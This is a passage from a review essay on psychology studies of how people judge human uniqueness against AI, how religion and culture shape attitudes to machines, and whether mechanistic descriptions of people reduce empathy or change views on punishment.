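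Researchers can separate the two accounts by comparing people who read that machines are impressive with people who read that machines are limited. Both groups would be thinking about machines, but only the first would have much reason to feel threatened.

### Whether people devalue what machines can do

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in three experiments with 920 people in China. The experiments focused mainly on agency rather than experience.

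In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little agency, and 80 read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

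| Average rating (1 to 7) | Read that robots have high agency | Read nothing | Read that robots have low agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much agency robots have | 5.18 | 4.41 | 3.06 |
| Agency is more essential for humans than for robots | 4.65 | 5.01 | 5.20 |

People who read about capable robots were less inclined to say that agency is essential for humans in particular than people who read nothing, by a little under half a standard deviation. Reading about feeble robots made no significant difference, so participants seem to have reacted only when the text stressed how capable robots were.

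Xu and colleagues conclude that people play down agency to keep humans distinct. But this is hard to establish from their question, which puts humans and robots at opposite ends of one scale. A participant who has just learned that ChatGPT communicates well might reasonably decide that a chatbot needs this ability as much as a person does. She would then choose a lower number, even if she still thought communication mattered just as much to people.

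The second experiment, with 350 people, added a measure of distinctiveness threat. The threat rating averaged 5.10 out of 7 among people who read about capable robots and 4.09 among those who read about limited ones. The importance of agency fell by 0.42 points, and the threat ratings statistically accounted for 0.08 of this, or about a fifth. Threat may explain even less than that, because the items, taken from the study by Ferrari and colleagues, do not show that people mind the blurring of the line between humans and machines.

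In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to change the threat directly. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behavior was enough to show humanlike agency. The other half read that it was not, because robots produce it by fundamentally different mechanisms. The first group rated agency as less essential to humans than the second did, but the passages accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the ratings.

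The second passage resembles Searle's Chinese room argument. It may have persuaded people that robots don't really have agency, rather than making them feel safer. If so, their ratings reflect what they believed about robots and can be explained without assuming a wish to protect human distinctiveness.

The second and third experiments also measured how much importance people gave to experience, with items about desires, personality and emotions. These are on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctive attributes, so if the threat explanation is right, people should have valued them more when robots seemed more capable. They did not do so in either experiment.

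This null result supports the idea that Santoro and Monin's participants were only making a comparison. All the participants in China had robots in mind, whether ChatGPT or a vacuum cleaner, and the robots' abilities made no difference to how much they valued feeling. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that thinking about robots at all may have kept these ratings high in both groups. A group that read nothing about robots would have helped, but the only experiment with such a group did not measure experience.

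### Whether people concede that an ability is not unique

For *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked people about uniqueness instead of importance. According to a post of the same title by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, 133 people with an average age of 40 took an online survey in which they rated their own capacities to act and to feel, and how far these capacities are unique to humans. They then read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions and gave the ratings again.

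After reading the examples, participants rated their own minds higher on both agency and experience, but they rated both capacities as less uniquely human.

The second change is hard to reconcile with the threat explanation. If people were defending a boundary between humans and machines, they should have insisted that only humans can feel, especially after seeing a machine think well. Instead they became somewhat more willing to attribute feeling to machines. A careful reasoner would not have gone that far, since a good answer to a hard question is little evidence that a machine feels anything. Some participants may have generalised from one ability to the others, as people do when they assume that a well-spoken stranger is also honest.

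People's higher ratings of their own minds fit the threat explanation better. pilyoung suggests that a protective mechanism lets people play down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves. A person can accept that humans in general are less unusual while becoming more confident about herself. However, the same people answered the questions twice, and thinking about their own minds the first time might have raised their ratings the second time, whatever they read in between.

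A survey of adolescents also links AI with a smaller perceived difference between humans and machines. In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in October and November 2024. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 10, how much humans and AI can plan and act on purpose, and how much each can feel. The researchers defined perceived human uniqueness as the human rating minus the AI rating.

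| Average rating (0 to 10) | Humans | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and doing things on purpose | 8.41 | 4.63 | 3.78 |
| Feeling emotions, sensations and drives | 8.69 | 2.71 | 5.98 |

At least half of the participants rated AI's capacity to feel at 1 or lower, so a minority must have given it much higher ratings.

Adolescents who used AI more saw a smaller difference between humans and AI. Each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use was associated with a difference 0.61 points smaller for agency and 0.79 for experience. Heavy users rated AI higher but did not rate humans significantly differently. A University of Waterloo study similarly found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it.

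Other answers from the adolescents make it doubtful that people learn to respect AI by getting to know it. The survey also measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit non-human things with human qualities, by asking, for example, how far the wind has intentions. Once Pan and colleagues took this tendency into account, AI use had no further link with the difference between humans and AI. Using a chatbot seems unlikely to cause such a general tendency. Adolescents who see minds in many things may instead be more attracted to AI, or may answer questions about it more generously.

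Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. A bored participant who chooses numbers near the middle of every scale will rate the wind and AI higher than most people do, and humans lower. The adolescents who scored high on anthropomorphism did rate humans lower on both agency and experience.

The measure of AI use is also broad. It includes unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint, which gives an adolescent little idea of what the best AI systems can do.

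Age had a separate effect. The difference between ratings of humans and AI was smaller in older adolescents, by about 0.3 points per year of age for agency and 0.2 points for experience. Older adolescents did not use AI more or rate it more highly, but they rated humans lower. Pan and colleagues suggest that stress or a growing awareness of human limitations might explain this. Belief in human uniqueness can evidently weaken without any change in what people think of machines.

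### Why the results differ

The four sets of results seem to conflict, but the researchers asked different questions.

| | What participants judged | Agency, or attributes shared with AI | Experience, or attributes distinctive to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Monin | how essential to being human | no change | more essential |
| Xu and colleagues | more essential for humans or for robots | shifts towards robots | no change |
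| Jacobs and colleagues | how unique to humans | less unique | less unique |
| Pan and colleagues | humans and AI separately | smaller difference among heavy users | smaller difference among heavy users |

Santoro and Monin's results are compatible with those of Jacobs and colleagues. After reading about AI, a woman might think that love matters more than anything else in a human life and be less certain that only humans can feel it. But these two answers would not help her keep humans distinct from machines, because she would have to stress something she was sure machines lacked.

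The disagreement about the abilities machines already have is harder to settle. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the choice of abilities, since earlier researchers had included features that people have long associated with machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds. Participants may have considered these unimportant to being human from the start, leaving little room for the ratings to fall. This explanation is reasonable for detecting sounds, but not for logic and language. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, say people have treated those two as defining features of humanity for centuries.

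The difference between the questions probably matters more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability is to being human, so a participant could accept that machines are capable of logic without changing her rating. With the question Xu and colleagues asked, a participant could say that planning had become more essential for robots only by moving away from saying it was essential for humans.

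The lists also group human qualities differently. Santoro and Monin counted morality among the qualities distinctive to humans, which participants rated as more essential after reading about advances in AI. Xu and colleagues counted it as part of agency, which became less essential in their experiments. Both teams averaged over several abilities, so participants may not have changed their minds about morality in either set of experiments. Researchers could check by asking the same people about each ability separately, both how essential it is to being human and whether machines have it.

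### Whether the list of human attributes is out of date

Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In their article for SPSP, the psychologists ask whether people who now routinely use these tools still feel threatened by advances in AI.

Which attributes people consider distinctively human also depends on what they believe about AI at the time. More recent surveys suggest that people still deny that machines have feelings, even if they credit them with considerable thought. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. Describing ChatGPT in human terms rather than as a computational system made no difference to these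 ratings.

In another survey, 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities (Sentience Institute, 2025). On average, they placed the AIs' agency between that of inanimate objects and ants, and gave them little capacity to feel. This can be consistent with the high ratings for ChatGPT's thinking, because agency here includes acting as well as thinking, and the AIs included self-driving cars and robots. Someone may think that ChatGPT reasons better than a dog and still doubt that it wants or decides anything.

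These surveys don't show how people now judge the other attributes on the distinctive list. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may well think it has a personality and a sense of humor. AI agents have also since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in September 2026, and such results may have changed how people think about creativity. Anyone who repeated the experiment now would first have to repeat the survey that sorted the attributes.

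The new sorting would be a useful test. Suppose people now think AI has a sense of humor but cannot love. If they value whatever machines lack, reading about AI should make them rate love, but no longer humor, as more essential. If they have a settled idea of the human essence, the effect should not depend on which attributes machines have acquired in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that people's ideas about human nature have been fairly stable. The adults Sherry Turkle described in 1984, when no computer could hold a sensible conversation, said that computers lacked emotion, intuition, spontaneity and a soul. In April 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, convened a panel on what AI might erode. Its *Preserving What Makes Us Human* lists intuition, vulnerability, embodiment and the capacity to reflect among the abilities that make people human. The panel's experts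 do not represent the public, and their purpose was to defend these abilities. Still, if people had been revising their idea of humanity to stay ahead of machines, the two lists would probably have less in common after 42 years of progress in computing.

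## How these beliefs differ between people, religions and cultures

The lists of human abilities from 1984 and 2026 both came from the United States. Their similarity could mean that people everywhere see humans this way, or only that Americans have kept the same outlook for four decades. If belief in human uniqueness comes from one worldview, such as Christianity, it should be rare among people who reject that worldview or grew up with a different one.

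A belief can be common everywhere and still vary in strength, just as nearly everyone likes sweet things but people who grew up drinking very sweet tea add more sugar to their tea. So even if religious people believe more strongly in human uniqueness, the belief need not come from religion.

### Religion and the belief in a separate mind

For *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013) surveyed 850 Finns, of whom 46 percent belonged to the Lutheran Church and 38 percent to no church. Participants rated 25 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The most popular view, with an average of 3.34, was that the mind differs from the brain but depends on it. The view that mind and body are fundamentally the same averaged 3.09, and dualism averaged 2.61.

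Religiosity correlated at 0.51 with dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body, and at 0.65 with belief in an afterlife. Religiosity and dualism therefore shared 26 percent of their variance, so there must have been many religious people who were not dualists and some dualists who were not religious. Dualism correlated more strongly with paranormal beliefs, such as belief in telepathy and omens (0.70), than with religiosity, so people can evidently become dualists without religious teaching.

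The dualist explanation implies that religious people should be especially reluctant to accept machine minds, but another of the Finnish results suggests the opposite. Riekki and his colleagues asked whether statements such as "Stars live in the sky" were literally true or metaphors. People who took more of them literally were more likely to be dualists (0.54) and to be religious (0.39). Taking such statements literally, like panpsychism, fits poorly with being sure that a robot has no mind. However, the test also included statements that treat thoughts and feelings as physical objects, and participants answered no questions about machines.

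Another, smaller study by Riekki and colleagues shows how easily researchers can exaggerate differences between groups. They recruited 73 people, partly through esoteric bookshops and the Finnish Association of Skeptics, and the correlation between religiosity and belief in an afterlife rose to 0.82. The researchers point out that convinced believers and sceptics were overrepresented, which probably inflated the correlation. Comparing priests with atheist philosophers would have the same problem.

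### Religious fundamentalism and reactions to androids

MacDorman and Entezari (2015), in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, surveyed more than 500 students at a university in the American Midwest about religious fundamentalism, which includes the belief that there is one fundamentally true religion. The students also rated 11 statements about whether humans differ from robots, such as "Human beings are fundamentally different from robots". Students who scored higher on fundamentalism tended to believe more strongly that humans differ from robots (a correlation of 0.56).

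Part of this link comes from the questionnaire itself, because one of its 11 statements is about God's image. In the statistical analysis, that statement grouped with the statements about religion instead of the other ten. The questionnaire also covers only robots, a weakness it shares with the Portuguese scale.

Still, the students' average scores suggest that the belief does not depend on religion, although fundamentalism seems to strengthen it. On average, the students disagreed with the fundamentalist statements (−1.51 on a scale from −4 to 4) but agreed that humans differ from robots (0.93 on a scale from −3 to 3). If the relation between the two scores is linear, students with the lowest possible fundamentalism score would average about 0.1 on the uniqueness questionnaire, which is almost neutral, and roughly half of them would lean towards agreeing that humans are different.

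The students also watched short videos of three androids. One protested when someone hurt its arm, and another told its creator that it would miss him. Fundamentalist students were less likely to see the androids as warm (a correlation of −0.24) and slightly more likely to find them eerie (0.12). Fundamentalism accounted for little more than 1 percent of the variance in eeriness. Gender had a stronger correlation with eeriness (0.28), with women finding the androids eerier than men did.

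MacDorman and Entezari used a statistical model to work out why fundamentalism had so little effect on how eerie androids seemed. In the model, fundamentalist students believed more strongly that humans differ from robots, and this belief went with more negative attitudes to robots, which made androids seem eerier. But among students with the same attitudes to robots, fundamentalists found androids slightly less eerie, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers speculate that belief in salvation and eternal life makes androids less disturbing, perhaps because androids remind people of death.

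The researchers built their model on the assumption that religion shapes attitudes to robots and not the reverse. This is reasonable, because most students probably learned about God before they thought much about robots. But the researchers acknowledge that both might come from a preference for clear-cut categories. A student who dislikes unclear boundaries might be drawn to strict religious teaching and also want a clear line between humans and machines.

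Grundke and colleagues used the same fundamentalism questionnaire in their experiments with descriptions of a robot called Ellix. More religious German speakers found the robot slightly eerier, with a correlation of 0.15, but among Americans the correlation was only 0.05 and not significant. Among the German speakers, people one standard deviation more religious rated the robot about 0.3 points eerier on a seven-point scale. Describing the robot as able to think and feel changed the rating by about five times as much.

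A robot's ability to think and feel raised eeriness ratings by about as much in the American sample as in the German-speaking one, even though the Americans scored higher on religiosity (2.87 against 2.03 out of 7). If religion made people dislike machines with minds, the Americans should have reacted more strongly. However, they were also 17 years older on average, which could have hidden a difference.

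Burleigh (2015) argues in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, a reply to MacDorman and Entezari, that researchers should examine how each individual responds instead of relying on group-level analyses. A correlation of 0.12 could mean that every fundamentalist finds androids very slightly eerier, or that a few find them horrifying and the rest do not care. These two possibilities would need different explanations.

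### Whether thinking about God makes people trust AI

Religion might make people more willing to rely on machines. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on matters such as films, food, mutual funds and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers.

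If this were right, religion could raise people's opinion of humanity in one way and lower it in another. A Christian might believe that God made humans in his image but also that they are weak and often wrong. She could then prefer a machine's advice about her pension to a person's and still be certain that the machine has no soul.

However, the main result did not replicate. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated five of the eight experiments, following the original procedures closely. They found no reliable effect and concluded that the evidence was less compelling than the original paper had suggested. FORRT's replication database entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, gives the first four effect sizes as correlations of 0.03,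 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 explains less than 0.1 percent of the variance.

Karataş and Cutright, who did the original research, propose in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions to think about God, and on what they already think of AI. Both proposals are plausible, especially as opinions of AI may have changed after ChatGPT appeared. But an effect that disappears when people's opinions of AI change a little is not a good explanation of how religious people in general react to machines.

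The original paper also reported that data on the use of robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, were consistent with the experiments. The data covered 53,563 people in 21 countries. Moore and his colleagues did not re-examine them, so the link between religion and the use of robo-advisers may be real. However, the data cannot establish that religion is the cause, because religious and non-religious people also differ in age, income and many other ways.

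### Religious people who ask chatbots for moral advice

More recent surveys provide better evidence that religious people are not especially hostile to AI. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies during 2025. Participants who were more religious said they asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.21 and 0.27). The link was slightly stronger when the researchers measured religiousness by how often people prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33), and it remained after they controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

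Religious people seem to consult chatbots about moral questions more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. The researchers also asked how often participants consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI-based. Considered alone, this general habit accounted for 81 percent of the link between religious practice and consulting chatbots in the first study, and 66 percent in the second. Someone who regularly discusses right and wrong with her congregation may also find it natural to ask a chatbot whether she should lend her brother money.

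The questions may have exaggerated the role of this habit. Participants reported how often they prayed, asked other people for advice and asked a chatbot, all on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to do all three often. This might also be why asking chatbots was more strongly linked to praying and attending services than to how religious participants said they were, which was measured on a different scale.

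Religious participants in the second study also saw chatbots as slightly more humanlike (a standardised weight of 0.22). One would expect the opposite if religion made people draw a sharper line between humans and machines. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who are used to thinking about unseen minds, such as God's, may more readily see a mind in a chatbot. But seeing chatbots as humanlike did not help predict who asked them for advice once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

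The table shows how much more closely religion is linked to what people believe about minds than to how they react to machines.

| Study | What the researchers compared with religion | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riekki and colleagues | believing that the mind is separate from the body | 0.51 | 26% |
| MacDorman and Entezari | believing that humans differ from robots | 0.56 | 31% |
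| MacDorman and Entezari | finding androids eerie | 0.12 | 1% |
| Grundke and colleagues, German speakers | finding a robot eerie | 0.15 | 2% |
| Grundke and colleagues, Americans | finding a robot eerie | 0.05 | less than 1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, two studies | asking chatbots for moral advice | 0.21 and 0.27 | 4% and 7% |

This pattern is not a contradiction, because a person can ask a chatbot a moral question without thinking that it has a mind, just as she can consult a book. If she is sure that only humans have souls, she may also worry less about a machine that seems human, because nothing it does could make it her equal. Religious people may object more when a machine takes over a role that they think requires a soul. Zheng and her colleagues mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash.

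AI may also affect religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in AI or in other areas of science. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction more. If this effect lasts, heavy AI users should tend to be less religious, so the effect cannot explain why religious Americans ask chatbots for advice more often than other Americans do.

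### What people in different countries count as human

Psychologists have compared ideas of humanness in several countries, though most of these comparisons contain little about machines. In *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups*, Bain, Park and colleagues (2009) studied Australians of British descent and ethnic Chinese. In one study, 200 participants judged how far various values and traits applied to Australians and to Chinese people. In another, 151 participants did the same for emotions. They also rated how uniquely human each characteristic was, and how much it was part of human nature.

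The researchers found that people who see another group as less human in one sense may see it as more human in the other, a pattern they call complementary attributions. A further study of 54 people found similar results with an indirect method. So people use Haslam's two senses of "human" to compare nationalities, as well as to compare humans with animals and robots.

The paper's title could mislead readers interested in machines. Bain and colleagues measured how much people attribute uniquely human characteristics to their own and other groups, not whether Australians or Chinese people believe more strongly that humans differ from everything else. An Australian who thinks Chinese people are less emotional presumably still thinks they are human and have minds.

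In a later study, *Folk conceptions of humanness*, Bain, Vaes and colleagues asked 315 Australians, Italians and Chinese people to describe humans in their own words. They wanted to avoid assuming that people everywhere think first of individual traits and emotions, since people in some cultures might think first of social obligations. The three groups named different characteristics and differed in how much they emphasised what is unique to humans and what is central to human nature.

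People may agree about what machines lack even if they disagree about what matters most in being human. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people in the same three countries agree on how humans differ from animals, robots and supernatural beings. In that earlier study, participants rated mental capacities that the researchers had chosen. An Italian and a Chinese participant might agree that robots lack emotions, although only one of them would have mentioned emotions when describing what a human is.

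If so, the denial of emotions to robots probably does not come from one religion or culture. It could still have a cause that all three countries share. When the ratings appeared in 2008, robots in Australia, China and Italy were much the same, and they gave people little reason to think they had feelings.

### Whether Shinto or Buddhism explains attitudes in Japan

Many writers say that people in Japan accept humanlike robots more easily because of Shinto and Buddhism. They argue that these traditions separate humans from the rest of nature less sharply than Christianity does, and allow that objects can have spirits. Grundke and her colleagues cite Castelo and Sarvary (2022) for the view that people in Eastern cultures influenced by these traditions may see fewer problems with machines that have humanlike abilities.

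Some Japanese customs do fit the argument. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, explain that some people in Japan believe objects such as dolls and scissors develop minds after long use, and hold a memorial ceremony for them before throwing them away. In traditional Christian thinking, by contrast, a mind is a special gift from God.

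Takahashi and his colleagues asked 500 Japanese adults to rate the mental capacities of seven beings and things, including an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a robot and a supercomputer. The robot and the supercomputer scored higher on agency than the friend. In the 2007 survey by Gray and her colleagues, respondents had rated a robot lower on agency than a human adult. Takahashi and his colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do, and connect this with animism, the belief that non-living things can have minds.

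The scoring method makes this result doubtful. Higher ratings for planning, memory and thought raised the agency score, but higher ratings for hunger, pain and fear lowered it. The supercomputer therefore gained agency relative to the friend because participants thought she could feel hungry and it could not. The second questionnaire, which used pairs of adjectives, had a similar problem, because things that seemed "biological" got lower scores for intelligence. So the participants may not have thought that a supercomputer plans or thinks better than their friend.

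Takahashi and his colleagues offered animism only as a hypothesis. They did not ask participants about their religion or whether they believed that objects have minds, so they could not check whether people with that belief credited machines with more agency. Even a large difference between Japan and the United States would not show that animism was the cause, because the two countries also differ in people's experience of robots, the stories they grow up with, and perhaps how they use rating scales.

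There are other reasons to doubt the claim. In a study that Ferrari and her colleagues cite, many Japanese respondents saw humanlike robots as a threat. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, people in China felt more threatened after reading about capable robots. Dang and Liu (2021) compared how people in the United States and China reacted to robots with and without minds. Grundke and her colleagues cite them among the researchers who found that people are often cautious or ambivalent about humanlike machines.

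Animism also occurs outside Japan. Nearly half the participants in the Finnish survey belonged to a Lutheran church, and some participants said it was literally true that stars live in the sky.

A better test would compare people within Japan. If Shinto or Buddhist belief leads people to accept robots, those who hold memorial ceremonies for dolls should be more willing than their neighbours to think a robot could have a mind. MacDorman and Entezari also suggested comparing Christian fundamentalists with strict believers in Buddhism, Taoism, Shinto and neo-Confucianism. If strict believers in all these traditions drew a sharp line between humans and robots, the cause would more likely be a liking for clear boundaries than the Christian teaching that God made humans in his image.

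### AI researchers and the American public

If a worldview determines what people think about machine minds, AI researchers should differ greatly from everyone else, because they build the machines, know how they work, and in many cases probably find it natural to think of the mind as a kind of computation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences with those of 825 American adults. The survey, conducted in May 2024, asked both groups when, if ever, an AI would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

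| Probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024, median | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034, median | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100, median | 70% | 60% |
| By 2100, average | 61% | 58% |
| By 2100, standard deviation | 34 points | 36 points |
| Never, median | 10% | 25% |
| Never, average | 29% | 37% |

The researchers were less likely than the public to think that AI will never have subjective experience. The difference was statistically significant but small, at a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. For the year 2100, the two groups' average estimates differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In a randomly chosen pair of one researcher and one member of the public, the researcher would probably give the higher estimate only slightly more than half the time.

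People disagreed far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviations for 2100 were larger than the 29 points or so that evenly spread answers would have produced, so many people must have been close to certain that AI will have experiences by then, and many others close to certain that it won't. Knowing how AI works evidently does not lead to agreement, even among people who have published research on it.

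The survey did not measure religion or belief in human uniqueness, so it cannot show why some researchers are so doubtful. Some may believe in souls, and others may agree with Marta, the veterinary nurse, that a mind needs the right chemistry. The public sample also includes both religious and non-religious people, so the survey does not compare a secular worldview with a religious one.

The groups differed most clearly in what they thought a machine could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to be a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought it necessary for any given task on the list. So when an AI does a therapist's work well, a researcher can easily say that it feels nothing. A member of the public who thinks therapy requires feeling has to conclude that the AI feels something,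 that it isn't really doing therapy, or that she was wrong about what therapy requires.

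## Whether describing people as machines changes how they are treated

Some people object to describing the mind as a machine because they think it harms people, whether or not the description is true. For example, a care home manager might tell a new nurse that a resident's grief for her husband is a fault in her brain chemistry, which the right tablets should correct. The nurse might think the manager is right about the chemistry and still dislike the remark, because she worries that staff who talk this way will stop sitting with the resident in the evenings.

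Someone can make this moral objection without denying that thought is computation or believing that humans are unique. She could object in the same way to a farmer who calls his cows milk machines. In a survey, though, she might disagree with the statement that the mind is a machine because she doesn't want to endorse that way of talking. Researchers would then wrongly count her among those who think it is false.

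### The case against the brain-computer metaphor

Neuroscientists compare the brain to a computer to explain the brain, and engineers use the same comparison to explain computers. Baria and Cross (2021) argue in *The brain is a computer is a brain* that these two uses get mixed together, leading people to underestimate the mind's complexity and overestimate the computer's wisdom.

Some computer scientists have warned that treating machines like people can lead to treating people like machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed the chatbot Eliza, was one of the first prominent critics to object to humanlike descriptions of computers on this ground, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In 1985 Edsger Dijkstra complained that writers on computer-assisted learning reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog. He thought this picture was inadequate even for dogs, writing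 that it "only captures a minute fraction of what is involved in being a ...".

Baria and Cross take no position on whether the brain is a computer. They point out that it is accurate to call a gun a hole-puncher, but an institution should stop promoting the phrase if people start using rifles on their paperwork. The example shows that a true description can be dangerous, but not that describing the brain as a computer is dangerous.

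Most of Baria and Cross's evidence concerns people who trust machines too much. When Stanford's medical centre gave administrators early access to COVID-19 vaccines, the administrators blamed an "algorithm", which was really a simple formula that a few people had designed. Front-line staff protested against the algorithm. Baria and Cross wonder whether the staff would have blamed the administrators if they had heard "formula" instead. Perhaps they would have, but nothing in the episode suggests that anyone thought less of human minds.

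Baria and Cross also give the example of software that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods it picks out, and the new arrests make the software pick out the same neighbourhoods again. This would happen whatever people called the software. They do cite experiments in which changing a single phrase, such as calling crime a virus rather than a beast, changed people's attitudes. These experiments make it plausible that calling the brain a computer has effects too, but they did not test that phrase.

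### Treating people like animals and treating them like machines

Haslam's two forms of dehumanization help make the objection more precise. Lopez (2020) explains in *Attitudinal Ambiguity and Dehumanization* that people who dehumanize others as animals still see them as able to feel emotions such as anger. Football crowds have treated black players as animals by throwing bananas at them. Sharp's sentencing study also concerned the animal form.

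In mechanistic dehumanization, people instead overlook others' feelings. For example, a warehouse manager who thinks of his staff as equipment might not consider that a night shift could make them miserable. This form is the relevant one when people are described as machines, because people deny feeling to machines more readily than they deny other traits.

A person can believe that the mind is a mechanism without dehumanizing anyone. Marta, the veterinary nurse, thinks every mind depends on chemistry and never doubts that her patients feel pain. Anyone who raises the moral objection therefore needs evidence that machine descriptions make people care less about others.

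People can also seem less human even when nobody has described them as machines. In six studies with 1,812 participants, Lopez examined reactions to people who lacked preferences, such as a favourite food or kind of music. Participants saw these people as less human than people with preferences, apparently because they seemed to lack a distinct identity. So even if describing people as machines has an effect, it is only one of several possible causes of mechanistic dehumanization.

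### Biological explanations and clinicians' empathy

The best evidence of harm comes from Lebowitz and Ahn's *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy* (2014). They asked American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians to read about imaginary patients. The text attributed some patients' symptoms to genes and brain abnormalities, and other patients' symptoms to events in their lives. The clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient.

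In the first study, 132 clinicians read about schizophrenia and social phobia, and in the second, 105 read about depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Clinicians in both studies felt less empathy when the explanation was biological, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). Medical doctors reported less empathy overall than other clinicians, but the type of explanation affected both.

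Real explanations usually mix biology with life history, so a third study gave 106 clinicians mixed explanations. Some listed four biological causes and one psychological cause, and others did the reverse. The clinicians again felt less empathy when most of the causes were biological. They also expected psychotherapy to help less in these cases and medication to help more.

However, these studies compared biological explanations with life histories, and a life history can arouse sympathy by itself. A clinician who reads that a patient was bereaved learns of something sad that happened to her, unlike one who reads a list of genes. Lebowitz and Ahn checked whether the life histories were more upsetting and found that they generally were not, but a clinician can feel sorry for a patient without being upset. The researchers acknowledge that the life histories may have raised empathy, rather than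 the biological explanations lowering it. A comparison group that read only the symptoms would have helped to settle this, although it would also have had less information about each patient.

Lebowitz and Ahn suggest two reasons for the result, neither of which they tested. Biological explanations may make patients seem like systems of interacting parts, which would be mechanistic dehumanization. Such explanations may also encourage essentialism, the belief that something permanent in patients' brains or genes makes them a different kind of person.

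These reasons have different implications for machine descriptions in general. If essentialism is responsible, the problem is the idea that patients differ from everyone else, which the claim that all minds are mechanisms does not imply. If a clinician thinks her own good moods depend on brain chemistry, the fact that a depressed patient's low moods also depend on it gives her no reason to see him as a different kind of person.

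Biological explanations of mental disorders may also have benefits. *Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis, and a Psychosocial Causal Explanation of Schizophrenia* describes a meta-analysis of 28 experiments in which such explanations reduced blame but made people more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to see patients as dangerous. However, *Languaging psychopathology* cites more recent evidence that these explanations may not reduce blame.

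### Mechanistic descriptions, responsibility and punishment

If a machine description makes people seem less responsible for what they do, others may be more lenient towards them. But people do not always think that a cause removes responsibility. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias, 2006) describes earlier surveys in which Nahmias and his colleagues asked hundreds of people about universes where past events determine everything that happens. Between two-thirds and four-fifths said that people in such a universe still act of their own free will and are responsible for their actions.

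Nahmias argues that people are troubled by descriptions in which the causes of an action bypass conscious thought. Suppose a woman turns down a job after comparing the salary with the length of the commute. She still seems responsible for the decision if someone says that her reasoning caused it, but she may seem like a bystander if someone says that brain chemistry caused it and does not mention her reasoning. Nahmias uses this difference to explain why mechanistic descriptions can seem to threaten responsibility when determinism alone does not.

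*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a related study about an imaginary technology that could predict every decision from brain scans. Most people did not think the technology would rule out free will and responsibility. This fits Nahmias's account, because a scan could predict a decision by detecting the person's reasoning.

Few people seem to think human choices are the only exception to physical causes. Nahmias asked 99 students to imagine that the universe began again and again from exactly the same conditions. Only nine said that a lightning bolt would always hit the same tree but that people would not always make the same choices.

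Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, tested whether a mechanistic view of people reduces the wish to punish. They first surveyed 244 Americans and found that those who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer (a standardised weight of 0.24). Belief in free will did not predict support for punishment as a way to benefit society (−0.02).

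They then asked students to sentence an imaginary man who had beaten someone to death. In the full version of the story, he would first receive a treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and longer detention would not deter anyone else. Students who still wanted to imprison him presumably thought he deserved it. The students chose from seven numbered sentences, of which number 3 was five years in prison after the treatment and number 4 was ten.

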